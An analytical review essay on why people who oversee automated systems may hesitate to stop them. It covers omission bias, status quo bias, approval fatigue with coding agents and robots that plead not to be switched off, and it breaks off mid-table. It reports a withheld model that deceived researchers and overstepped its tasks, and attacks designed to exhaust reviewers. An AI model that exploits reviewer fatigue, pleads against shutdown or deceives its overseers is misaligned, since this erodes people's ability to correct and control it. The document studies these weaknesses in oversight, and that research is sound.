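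Most of the students who made this distinction about John and explained it clearly said that he played a larger part in causing the harm when he spoke. A hospital manager could reason the same way. If she leaves a faulty system running and it ranks a dying patient as low priority, the software, the vendor and the nurse who followed the recommendation all seem to have helped cause the harm. If she shuts the system down and a patient deteriorates in a longer queue, her decision is the obvious cause.

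These were judgments of other people's morality, but Spranca and colleagues also ran an experiment that was much closer to an overseer's decision. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. The 48 participants rated treating and not treating from the point of view of a physician, a patient and a public health official. They favoured leaving the infection untreated in only 19 of the 144 comparisons (13%). When the percentages were reversed, they favoured the riskier treatment in 3 of 144. So a few people will accept a greater risk to avoid acting, but most choose the lower risk when they are told the probabilities.

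The public health official, who decides for many patients at once, has the role most like the manager's. When participants took this role, they rated inaction an average of 23 points higher than treatment on a 200-point scale across both versions, compared with 11 points when they took the role of physician. The difference between the roles could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think officials are less biased.

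Some critics suspected that omission bias appears mainly when people compare a harmful act and a harmful omission side by side. To test this, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* with 313 people, who each saw only one ending per story. Those who read about the harmful act rated it more immoral than others rated the harmful omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. The replication succeeded, but it covered only the moral judgments, not the treatment decisions.

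*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), a meta-analysis of 49 effects in 21 samples, gives the best overall estimate of omission bias. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anywhere from small to fairly large. The effects were weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. Tests for publication bias, which occurs when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections.

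The evidence for omission bias is strongest for moral judgments, and the manager is making a decision, so the estimate of 0.45 probably overstates the direct effect on her. Omission bias could also influence her indirectly. If she expects colleagues or journalists to blame her more for harm from a shutdown than for harm from a renewal, their moral judgments become part of her decision.

### What a strong bias would do to the threshold

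A 1990 experiment by Ritov and Baron gives a rough idea of how far a strong omission bias could shift a decision. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill. They stated the highest risk of death from the vaccine that they would accept. Most answered well below 9 in 10,000, and the average among this group was about 5 in 10,000, so they treated a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from the flu.

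Critics such as Connolly and Reb have objected that vaccination is an unusually complicated moral question and that asking people to trade off small probabilities is a confusing way to measure their preferences. The factor of two is therefore more useful as an example of a strong bias than as an estimate of a typical one.

In the one-month triage example, a sound system provides a benefit of 10, a faulty one causes harm of 40, and shutting the system down causes disruption of 5. An unbiased manager would stop the system if the probability of a fault were above 30%. A biased manager gives double weight to any harm caused by her own action. If the system runs until she stops it, she counts the disruption as 10, and her threshold for stopping rises to 40%. If the system's permission lapses unless she renews it, renewing is the action, so she counts the harm from a faulty system as 80 and her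 threshold falls to about 17%.

The same bias would make her too lenient when the system runs by default, wrongly leaving it on at a 35% probability of a fault, and too strict when it stops by default, wrongly letting it lapse at 25%. If the system is already paused and the disruption is over, an unbiased manager would restart it whenever the probability of a fault was below 20%, but the biased manager would wait until the probability fell to about 11%.

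### How strongly people favour the present state

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance or divide a safety budget. Some students saw a neutral list of options, while others saw a version that described one option as the current arrangement. Students generally chose an option most often when it was the current arrangement and least often when something else was.

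From these answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that the percentage of students choosing an option when it was the status quo was 17 plus 0.83 times the percentage choosing it from a neutral list. An option that half the students would choose from a neutral list of two would attract about 59% as the status quo. One with 10% support would rise to about 25%, and one with 90% would gain less than 2 points. If the same formula applied to managers, keeping the system would gain the most support from being the status quo when few of them would otherwise choose it.

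In another question, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and farmers during a drought. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000 in an earlier drought, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. The earlier allocation influenced the students even though they hadn't made it, so a predecessor's renewals might similarly influence a new triage manager. Part of this influence could be reasonable, since a predecessor's decision may reflect information that the newcomer lacks.

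Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions in two experiments with more than 600 people in total. They found good support for the bias in the questions about budgets, investments and jobs, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. They suggest that changing the colour would cost almost nothing and have a predictable result, but that participants might have imagined costs or risks in the other changes. If so, some of the apparent bias is a sensible response to costs that the experimenter didn't mention. A hospital that stops using triage software faces real switching costs.

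Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If the manager considered replacing the software with a system that missed fewer urgent cases but worked more slowly, she would count the slower service as a loss and the better detection as a gain. She might then reject the replacement even if she would have chosen it when the hospital had neither system.

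### When people chose the present state themselves

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tested whether people stick with their own earlier choices, which is closer to history dependence than the water commissioner's inherited status quo. Students leased aircraft for an airline in each of two consecutive years, with no cost for changing the fleet. Some received a good forecast and then a bad one, and others received them in the opposite order.

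In the version with the clearest result, 62% of students who began with a bad forecast leased a large fleet. Among those who received the bad forecast second, after mostly leasing large fleets in the good year, 79% leased a large or nearly large one. The forecast was the same, so the earlier choice seems to have influenced the later one. However, the comparison is less exact because the second decision offered two intermediate fleets that weren't available in the first. Two of the four versions of the task showed a significant effect.

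This is some of the most relevant evidence that past approvals affect the next decision, but it is weak. Students made only one earlier choice, so the study can't show whether the effect grows with more choices. No group inherited a fleet from someone else, so students may have been anchored to their own decision or to the fleet the airline already had. Xiao and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the study.

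Harvard employees could change their health insurance plan every year, but only about 3% did. In 1986, the older Blue Cross plan covered 43% of employees aged 42 to 51 who had first enrolled before 1980, compared with 23% of those the same age who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Employees who had enrolled earlier were more likely to have the older plan in every age group. Long-standing members therefore chose differently from newcomers who were offered the same plans, much as an experienced manager might choose differently from a new one.

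Some of them may have had a good reason, such as wanting to keep a doctor they knew. The cost of switching is a less convincing explanation in a second example, the pension funds of American academics, because members could change how they divided future contributions between bonds and shares for free. Only 28% had ever done so, after an average of 12 years in the scheme.

Baron and Ritov point out that keeping the status quo required no action in studies like these. The employees may have been attached to their plans, reluctant to act, or not thinking about the decision at all. A manager who receives a report every month and has to discuss it is less likely to overlook the choice, so she may shut a system down more often than the very low switching rates suggest.

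### Missed chances to stop

Inaction inertia means that people who pass up a good chance to act are less likely to take a later, poorer one, even if it is still worth taking. Someone who missed a ski pass at $40 might refuse one at $90, although the normal price is $100. *The consequences of doing nothing* (Tykocinski and Pittman, 1998) explains this as a way to avoid regret, since buying the pass at $90 would remind the skier of the missed $40 price.

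The effect has replicated reasonably well. FORRT's *Inaction inertia* lists two replications of the original 1995 study. One had mixed results, depending on the scenario. The other, by Fatori, Feldman and colleagues, found the effect in Brazil.

An overseer can miss a good chance to stop in the same way. Suppose an incident report raises the probability of a fault to 69% when the triage licence has three months left. Ignoring disruption, stopping now would save about 74 on average compared with letting the system run to the end of the licence. If the manager waits two months and learns nothing new, stopping would save only about 25. She should still stop, but doing so would draw attention to the 49 she could have saved by acting earlier. If inaction inertia applies, she might let the last month run.

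Unlike omission bias and status quo bias, inaction inertia would make a manager's decision depend on her own history, because a newcomer would have no missed chance to regret. But the number of past approvals matters less than whether the manager ever had a good reason to stop and didn't. Eleven renewals after clean reports involve no missed chances. Inaction inertia also doesn't predict reluctance when the evidence keeps getting worse, because the later chance to stop may then be better than the first. It applies best to a manager who ignored one alarming report and now has less to gain from acting on it.

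### Regret after a bad report

Omission bias may lead a manager who receives a bad report to leave the system running rather than risk causing harm by shutting it down. Research on regret gives this some support. In an experiment in Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper, one investor kept his shares and another switched to different ones. Both ended up with the same result, and each would have done better with the other choice. About two-thirds of the 62 students thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better. A manager who expected regret to work like this would worry more about an unnecessary shutdown than about an equally harmful renewal.

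One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not having done something unusual than having done it. In some situations, though, acting is the normal thing to do. A later paper by the same researchers, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov, 2004), discusses evidence from Prentice and Koehler of a separate bias towards what is normal, which can be mistaken for omission bias in experiments. After eleven renewals, signing a twelfth may feel normal even though it is an act. This is one way a long run of approvals could matter, but none of these experiments tested it.

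After a bad outcome, acting can seem more normal than doing nothing. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) described two football coaches whose teams had lost a match. One had brought in three new players and the other had changed nothing. With no information about earlier matches, 78% of participants thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When participants learned that both teams had also lost their previous match, that share fell to 31%. Most now expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing, presumably because a coach is supposed to respond to a loss.

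Jamison and colleagues also found that people expected slightly more regret after harmful omissions than after harmful acts. But the characters in their stories wanted to cause the harm, so participants may have expected regret over not having tried harder. The finding is therefore little evidence about a manager who wants to protect patients.

The coaches' story suggests that, after a bad report, a manager might regret inaction more than a shutdown. If so, managers would tend to choose against the default. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, tested this in four experiments with 776 people, using a version of the radar-proof plane story in which participants had started the project themselves. After the news of the competitor's better product, some participants read that the project would close unless they authorised more money,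 while others read that it would continue unless they ordered it to stop.

Participants were more willing to continue a project when continuing required an act, the opposite of what we would expect if reluctance to act were the main influence. In the first experiment, their average willingness to continue, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 57 when the project would end by default and 40 when it would continue by default. The gap was about 10 points in the other experiments, and the pooled effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). Any omission bias that participants had would have reduced this effect, so their urge to do something must have outweighed it.

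For the triage manager, this means that a bad report could weaken or reverse the effect of the default:

- If the system runs until she stops it, an urge to act would favour shutdown. This would work against both omission bias and status quo bias.
- If its permission lapses unless she renews it, the same urge would favour renewal. An expiring permission might then offer the least protection at the reviews where the evidence was worst.
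- If an alarm has already started a shutdown, cancelling it would be the act. But she might feel that the alarm had already dealt with the problem, leaving her with less need to do anything.
- If a colleague paused the system after the report, she might likewise feel that the hospital had responded. Restarting it would be an act, but not an obvious response to bad news.

Only the first two resemble Feldman and Wong's experiments. The last two are guesses about how the urge to act would work when someone or something else has already acted.

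The evidence is limited even for the first two. All four experiments used the same imaginary story and measured willingness to continue, not actual decisions. The options included the words "take action" and "take no action", which may have made acting sound more appealing. Because everyone had started the project themselves, the experiments can't show whether a newcomer would feel the same urge.

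In a real review, it might also be less clear what counts as acting. Feldman and Wong gave some participants a version without these labels. In one experiment, 78% of these participants said that the project would proceed if they did nothing, but they split almost evenly over whether proceeding required action or inaction. Similarly, a manager who signs a form to keep a system running could see her signature as an action or as letting things continue.

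The manager's role gives her another reason not to excuse inaction. Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people judge omissions more harshly when someone's role carries responsibility. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that role responsibility changes the size of omission bias, but their results on this were inconclusive. John had no duty to protect his tennis opponent, but the manager's job includes protecting patients from a faulty system. Once a bad report is on file, she would find it hard to argue that she had no part in the harm.

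Omission bias is therefore probably a weaker obstacle to shutdown after a bad report than before one, at least for a system that runs until someone stops it. But the manager could respond to the report without stopping the system, by ordering an audit, asking the vendor for an update or retraining the nurses. Similarly, the coach who changed his team brought in three players rather than withdrawing from the league. Any of the manager's options might be the right response, but each would let her feel that she had acted while the system kept running. Feldman and Wong's participants could only continue or stop, so their experiments don't show how many people would have chosen something in between.

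## Evidence from people who approve, interrupt and switch off machines

People who use AI coding agents decide whether to let a machine proceed far more often than a hospital manager does. A coding agent is software that writes and runs computer programs over many steps on its own. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, needed a user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could refuse a single step, interrupt the agent while it worked, or turn on automatic approval for every step.

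Approving one step of a coding agent's work is like a nurse accepting one recommendation in the triage example. Turning on auto-approval is an extension, because it gives the agent more unsupervised time. Giving up the agent altogether would be equivalent to a shutdown. The figures on coding agents therefore show how closely people check a machine they have approved many times. They are only indirect evidence of how willing people would be to stop it.

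### What users approve and when they interrupt

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic puts the figure at 97%. The company links these rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, though. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were still willing to say no, although plans may be easier to judge than other requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. For example, a request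 to run a setup script can look routine even though the script contains code the user has never seen. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how behaviour differs with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

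Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, a long series of approvals doesn't make users passive.

However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who interrupts to correct a detail usually expects the agent to carry on. Also, a user who has turned on auto-approval no longer gets prompts to refuse, so she has to interrupt to block a step she could previously have blocked by clicking "no". Interruptions could therefore rise even if she were watching no more closely than before.

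### Why experienced users might check less

Experienced users may check the agent less because they have learned that it is reliable, which would be a reasonable response. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Users' accounts suggest this is only part of the explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked more when the stakes were high, and that repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile.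 Some hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking less, but a visible failure could make them attentive again.

The auto-approval rate could also have risen without any individual user changing. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users turn on auto-approval from the start, the other 80 never do, and everyone who stays uses the agent equally often. If all 20 stay and 50 of the other 80 leave, auto-approvers make up 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, so the rate doubles only because of who left. The users with 750 sessions were certainly unusual. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day or more.

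The product's default settings may also matter, because everyone started with manual approval and some people who wanted auto-approval from the start may have taken a while to find it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

Observational data can't separate these explanations because they all change together. Someone in her 750th session has seen more evidence of how the agent performs than a new user has, and has probably approved more steps. She may also be using a better model, and she is one of the users who didn't quit. Following the same people over time would remove the effect of users quitting, but their evidence, habits and past approvals would still accumulate together.

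Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight also weakens the overseer's abilities. People who rely on automation get less practice at the work themselves, so they become worse at noticing when it goes wrong. This complicates the comparison between an experienced manager and a newcomer. If the newcomer caught a fault that the experienced manager missed, the cause might be the experienced manager's lost skill or attention rather than reluctance to reverse her approvals. In that case, she might shut the system down at once if somebody pointed out the fault.

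### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic described the most relevant experiment on repeated approvals in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic reports that about 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

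This is unusually direct evidence on whether scrutiny falls as approvals accumulate, and the fall is hard to justify as learning from earlier harmless prompts. Suppose fifty such prompts lower a tester's estimate that the next command is dangerous from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If the command's wording is 10,000 times more likely in a dangerous command than in a harmless one, reading it should still raise her estimate to about 91%, compared with 99% without the fifty prompts, so she should refuse in both cases. Most of those who approved the command late in a session were therefore probably not reading it carefully, or didn't care what happened in a test environment that wasn't theirs.

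Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly chose when the dangerous command would appear. If it didn't, testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start, for example by working faster and reading less. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, and about 95% did so later. Even if the number of earlier prompts caused the whole difference, it would add only about 12 percentage points to an already high failure rate.

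The experiment also does not show that testers felt committed to their earlier approvals, because boredom or a habit of clicking the same button would produce the same fall. A rest might relieve boredom but would not remove a wish to be consistent. The triage manager has a month between reviews, so she is unlikely to be tired from the last one, although she could still have fallen into the habit of signing.

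If fatigue is the cause, asking for approval more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model, not an experiment on people. As a rough illustration based on Anthropic's figures, a user would block about 5% of dangerous commands if a safeguard flagged them all but only after routine prompts had exhausted her, and about 8.5% if it flagged only half of them but reached her while she was fresh. Attackers could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

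Another controlled study found no sign that more prompts make people more lenient, at least over a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

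| How the participant supervised | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Decided only on actions that a model referred to her | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set rules in advance, then decided on actions marked "ask" | 10.9 | 67% |

The people who answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of the overreaching actions. But the study took only about eleven minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter. The three arrangements also differed in ways other than the number of prompts.

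Selection partly explains the 67%, because people who had set a rule of "never" for a type of action weren't prompted about it. But 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the first. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken precautions, although Yan didn't test this. Yan also recruited some extra participants for this group alone, so not everyone was randomly assigned.

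*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each, but it compared ways of displaying information, not histories of approval. A better design would follow the method in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which divides an algorithm's effect on a given decision into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. Suppose a recommendation to continue raises approvals by 10 percentage points among managers seeing such advice for the first time, and by 25 points among those who have received it for eleven months. The habituation effect is then 15 points. It could arise because the experienced managers follow the advice more often, or because they follow it in different kinds of cases.

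Habituation in this sense comes from receiving the advice, not from approving, so the experiment would also need a group that received the advice but made no decisions.

Software that takes over approvals can make mistakes about past consent. Anthropic's automated check uses a language model to judge whether the user has authorised an action. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised, in some cases because the user had approved a similar one earlier. In those cases the model misjudged how much the earlier approval covered, rather than defending an earlier decision of its own.

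### When an agent analyses the evidence

A manager might also ask an AI agent to analyse the monthly data before she decides. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

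On the four analytical choices, people chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the four earlier leanings alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

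An agent could therefore influence a shutdown decision without giving any advice on shutdown, and this influence doesn't depend on earlier approvals. It might suggest leaving out patients whose records are incomplete, or comparing this month with an unusually bad one. Either choice could be defensible and still make the triage system look safer. The manager might not realise how much the agent had contributed, since only 15% of the analysts mentioned it when explaining their choices.

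### Robots that ask to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people work with a small humanoid robot called Nao, then gave them the choice of switching it off (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*). For 43 of them, the robot objected, saying it was afraid of the dark and begging them not to switch it off. Thirteen of the 43 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots, especially when they beg*.

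Some of the delay may have come from surprise rather than sympathy. People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine during the task and then objected to being switched off. Horstmann and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot.

Bartneck and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2007 with a talking, cat-like robot that also begged to stay on. This time the experimenter insisted, and everyone eventually switched it off. People hesitated about three times as long when the robot had been agreeable and intelligent as when it had been neither, as Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) note in *Punishable AI*. Bartneck and colleagues also repeated Milgram's procedure with a Lego robot as the learner, and all twenty participants gave it the strongest shock.

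These results suggest that a robot's objections can slow people down but seldom stop them if someone in charge tells them to go ahead. When switching the robot off was optional, though, 30% of those who heard it object declined to do it. The robots and procedures differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with Milgram's variations, where the experimenter's instructions mattered a great deal.

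None of this shows that earlier approvals make a shutdown harder. The participants had just met the robot and hadn't reviewed it before. Leaving it on also did no harm, so the thirteen who left it on weren't failing to stop a dangerous machine.

Rossmy and colleagues asked 20 people to punish an insect-like robot for leaving its path in a series of steps, first by scolding it, then by shining a light at its sensor, and finally by breaking its legs. Participants preferred the more abstract punishments and felt uncomfortable with the human-like ones. Because everyone began with scolding, the experiment can't show whether the gradual increase made people more willing to break the robot's legs than if they had been asked to do that first.

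### Withdrawing one model and holding back another

Two decisions by OpenAI show how stopping a system in use can differ from declining to release one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after offering newer models alongside it for about six months.

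The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests.

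OpenAI had recently approved several similar systems, launching GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, so releasing it would have resembled an extension. These approvals didn't prevent a refusal, but one case can't show whether they made refusing harder.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was easier in several ways than withdrawing GPT-4o. The public had never used the new model, so nobody had become attached to it or built work around it. OpenAI gave up whatever the new model would have earned, but its customers still had GPT-6 Astra and lost nothing they already used. Status quo bias would also have favoured holding the new model back, because that kept things as they were, whereas the same bias made the removal of GPT-4o harder to accept.

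But OpenAI also had different reasons for the two decisions, so the difference in outcomes doesn't measure how much harder it is to stop a system already in use. It removed GPT-4o in 2025 because it had a replacement, not because a safety test had gone badly. If it had found a serious danger in GPT-4o, it might have kept the model offline despite the complaints. A fairer comparison would need two similar systems with the same fault, discovered before release in one and after in the other.

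GPT-4o's return isn't good evidence of history dependence either. OpenAI's executives had approved the model for over a year, but a new chief executive with no part in those approvals would have faced the same angry subscribers. Subscribers' attachment to the model could be a legitimate reason to delay shutting it down, as could a hospital department's reliance on its triage software. The six-month delay gave users time to adjust while newer models were available, but a delay that long would be much harder to defend for a system that was harming patients.

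## How the effects combine over a series of reviews

At a single review, the triage manager could be reluctant to act, attached to her earlier approvals, and unwilling to write off what the hospital has spent. These effects might add up, overlap or cancel out. A calculation shows how each possibility would affect her decision, although its numbers are invented and nobody has measured the real ones.

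### A felt cost of stopping

At the last monthly review before the licence expires, an unbiased manager shuts the system down if the probability of a fault is above 20%. Suppose that stopping also feels to her like a loss of s, although it costs the hospital and its patients nothing. This felt cost has two parts:

s = a + bn

Here a is her reluctance to act, n is the number of earlier approvals, and b is the amount each approval adds. Continuing is worth 10 − 50p, where p is the probability of a fault. She compares this with −s instead of 0, so she continues while p is below (10 + s)/50.

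Let a be 2 and b be 0.5. With no earlier approvals, s is 2 and her threshold is 24%. After twelve approvals, s is 8 and the threshold is 36%. If the probability of a fault is 30%, she would then continue at an expected loss of 5, while a newcomer who was just as reluctant to act would stop. If the probability is 22%, both would wrongly continue, so comparing their decisions would reveal no bias.

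Even after twelve approvals, her reluctance to stop the system changes her decision only when the probability of a fault is between 20% and 36%. At 10%, she should let it run regardless of that reluctance. At 69%, the probability after an early incident report in the first version of the example, she would stop it despite her earlier approvals.

But a vendor could take advantage of the higher threshold. At a 30% probability of a fault, the vendor in the earlier example had to offer a weak test to keep its system running. With a manager whose threshold was 36%, it wouldn't need to offer one.

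### Steady growth or levelling off

The formula assumes that every approval adds the same amount. If each one instead adds half as much as the one before, starting at 0.5, their total never exceeds 1 and the threshold never passes 26%. In an intermediate case, the total could keep growing but ever more slowly, rising by 0.5 each time n + 1 doubles.

| Earlier approvals | Each adds the same | Each doubling adds the same | Each adds half as much as the last |
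|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 26% | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 26.8% | just under 26% |
| 12 | 36% | 27.7% | just under 26% |

Whether reluctance grows with the number of approvals depends on which column is most accurate. In the last column, the twelfth review is hardly any harder than the second. At a 30% probability of a fault, only steady growth leads to a wrong renewal, and only from the seventh approval onwards.

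The columns are identical after one approval, which is all that most of the experiments on foot-in-the-door and escalation provide. After two approvals they differ by half a percentage point at most. An experiment would need much longer series to tell them apart. (All this concerns renewals. With extensions, the harm itself can pile up, as in Akerlof's model, even if b is zero.)

### Evidence from longer series

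The largest body of data on repeated commitments comes from penny auctions, online auctions in which every bid carries a nonrefundable fee. The latest bidder wins if nobody else bids before a short countdown ends. A bidder's earlier bids don't improve her chance of winning, so they shouldn't make her less likely to give up.

In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, Augenblick (2016) analysed 13 million bids by more than 129,000 users of the site Swoopo, where each bid cost 75 cents. Players who had placed only a few bids in an auction had a more than 10% chance of leaving after the next one, compared with less than 1% for those who had placed hundreds. Part of this gap arises because keen bidders stay longer. When Augenblick compared the same people at different levels of spending, each doubling of their spending in an auction lowered their chance of leaving by about 1.9 percentage points.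 In auctions that didn't allow automated bidding, the figure was about 1.3 points.

The auctions are good evidence that persistence grows well beyond the first commitment, but weaker evidence about the shape of that growth. The growth looks like the middle column of the table, since going from 1 bid to 2 has the same effect as going from 64 to 128, but the regression used the logarithm of spending, so its form assumes that growth slows down. *Learning through simultaneous play* (Gonçalves and Fonseca, 2016) also found that bidders became less likely to drop out as they placed more bids.

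The amount each bidder had spent wasn't randomly assigned, though. A person who wanted a camera badly on Tuesday and only mildly on Friday would bid more and stay longer on Tuesday, even if sunk costs didn't influence her. Each bid was also both a decision and a payment, whereas renewing software under a prepaid licence costs nothing extra. If bidders stayed because of the money they had spent, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of approvals.

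Augenblick also found that money players had recently spent in other auctions had almost no influence, so a manager's approvals of other systems might not count towards n. The effect faded with experience, but it came close to zero only among people who had placed between 30,000 and 60,000 bids, which is far more decisions than a manager who holds twelve reviews a year will ever make.

Repetition can affect choices even when people pay nothing. In the experiments reported in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025), people repeatedly chose among abstract images that gave small rewards, and later chose between images from different sets. They tended to prefer images they had picked more often, even when the alternative gave equal rewards. In the model that fitted best, each time a person chooses an option, its "repetition bias"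 moves a fixed share of the way towards a ceiling. If the share is a half, the bias grows as shown in the last column. Choosing something else reduces the bias, so one refusal would undo part of the bias built up by a run of approvals.

But Wagner and colleagues compared their model with other theories of how people learn values, not with a version in which the bias grows steadily, so the levelling off is again partly an assumption.

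Two other studies of quick, repeated choices suggest that the influence of earlier choices can grow over a series. *Multiscale Computation and Dynamic Attention in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Akaishi and colleagues in which people judged the direction of movement on a screen. Their earlier answers biased later ones, and the bias accumulated from trial to trial. In *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences*, people made 50 choices in a row and appeared to repeat their previous choice more often as the series went on and when switching cost more. Some of that repetition could be learning, because one option was better in two of the three conditions. The choices in both studies were minor and close together, so the results may reflect habits that wouldn't last through a month between reviews.

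At least one foot-in-the-door study, the French paper *Binding communication applied at recycling*, compared people who performed one small committing act with people who performed two in succession. Six weeks later, all the groups reported changes in how they sorted their rubbish, and the effect was larger after two acts than after one, and larger when the acts were more demanding. This supports an effect that grows from the first approval to the second, but every column of the table predicts that growth. The study also relied on people's self-reports of their recycling.

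The share of students who continued in Jackson and colleagues' repeated plane story fell, but b could still have been positive. If each approval raised the manager's threshold by 1 percentage point and each bad report raised the probability of a fault by 6 points, she would soon stop despite her growing reluctance. Penny auctions show this growth more clearly because another bid doesn't bring a new report that the prize is bad.

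The students' falling confidence may have mattered too, since those who were less confident after one decision were less likely to continue at the next. Repeated failure may therefore reduce persistence by lowering confidence, whereas a long run of clean reports would not lower it.

### When the effects oppose each other

If the system's permission lapses unless the manager renews it, continuing requires action, so a changes sign. If a is −2 and each approval raises her threshold by the same amount, the threshold starts at 16%, which is too strict. After four approvals it reaches 20%, which is correct only because the two biases cancel. After twelve it is 28%, which is too lenient. If each approval instead adds half as much as the last, the threshold never passes 18%, and she remains slightly too strict however often she renews.

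Status quo bias doesn't reverse in this way, so changing the default would move the threshold less if part of *a* came from that bias.

A bad report may reverse the sign again. Feldman and Wong found that people were more willing to continue a failing project when continuing required an act. Before the main experiments, they ran a pretest with 317 people to check that bad news creates an urge to act. It did, by a very large margin: the tendency to take action was 2.18 standard deviations stronger after bad news about a project than after good news. The effect on willingness to continue was much smaller:

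| Experiment | Participants | Effect in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
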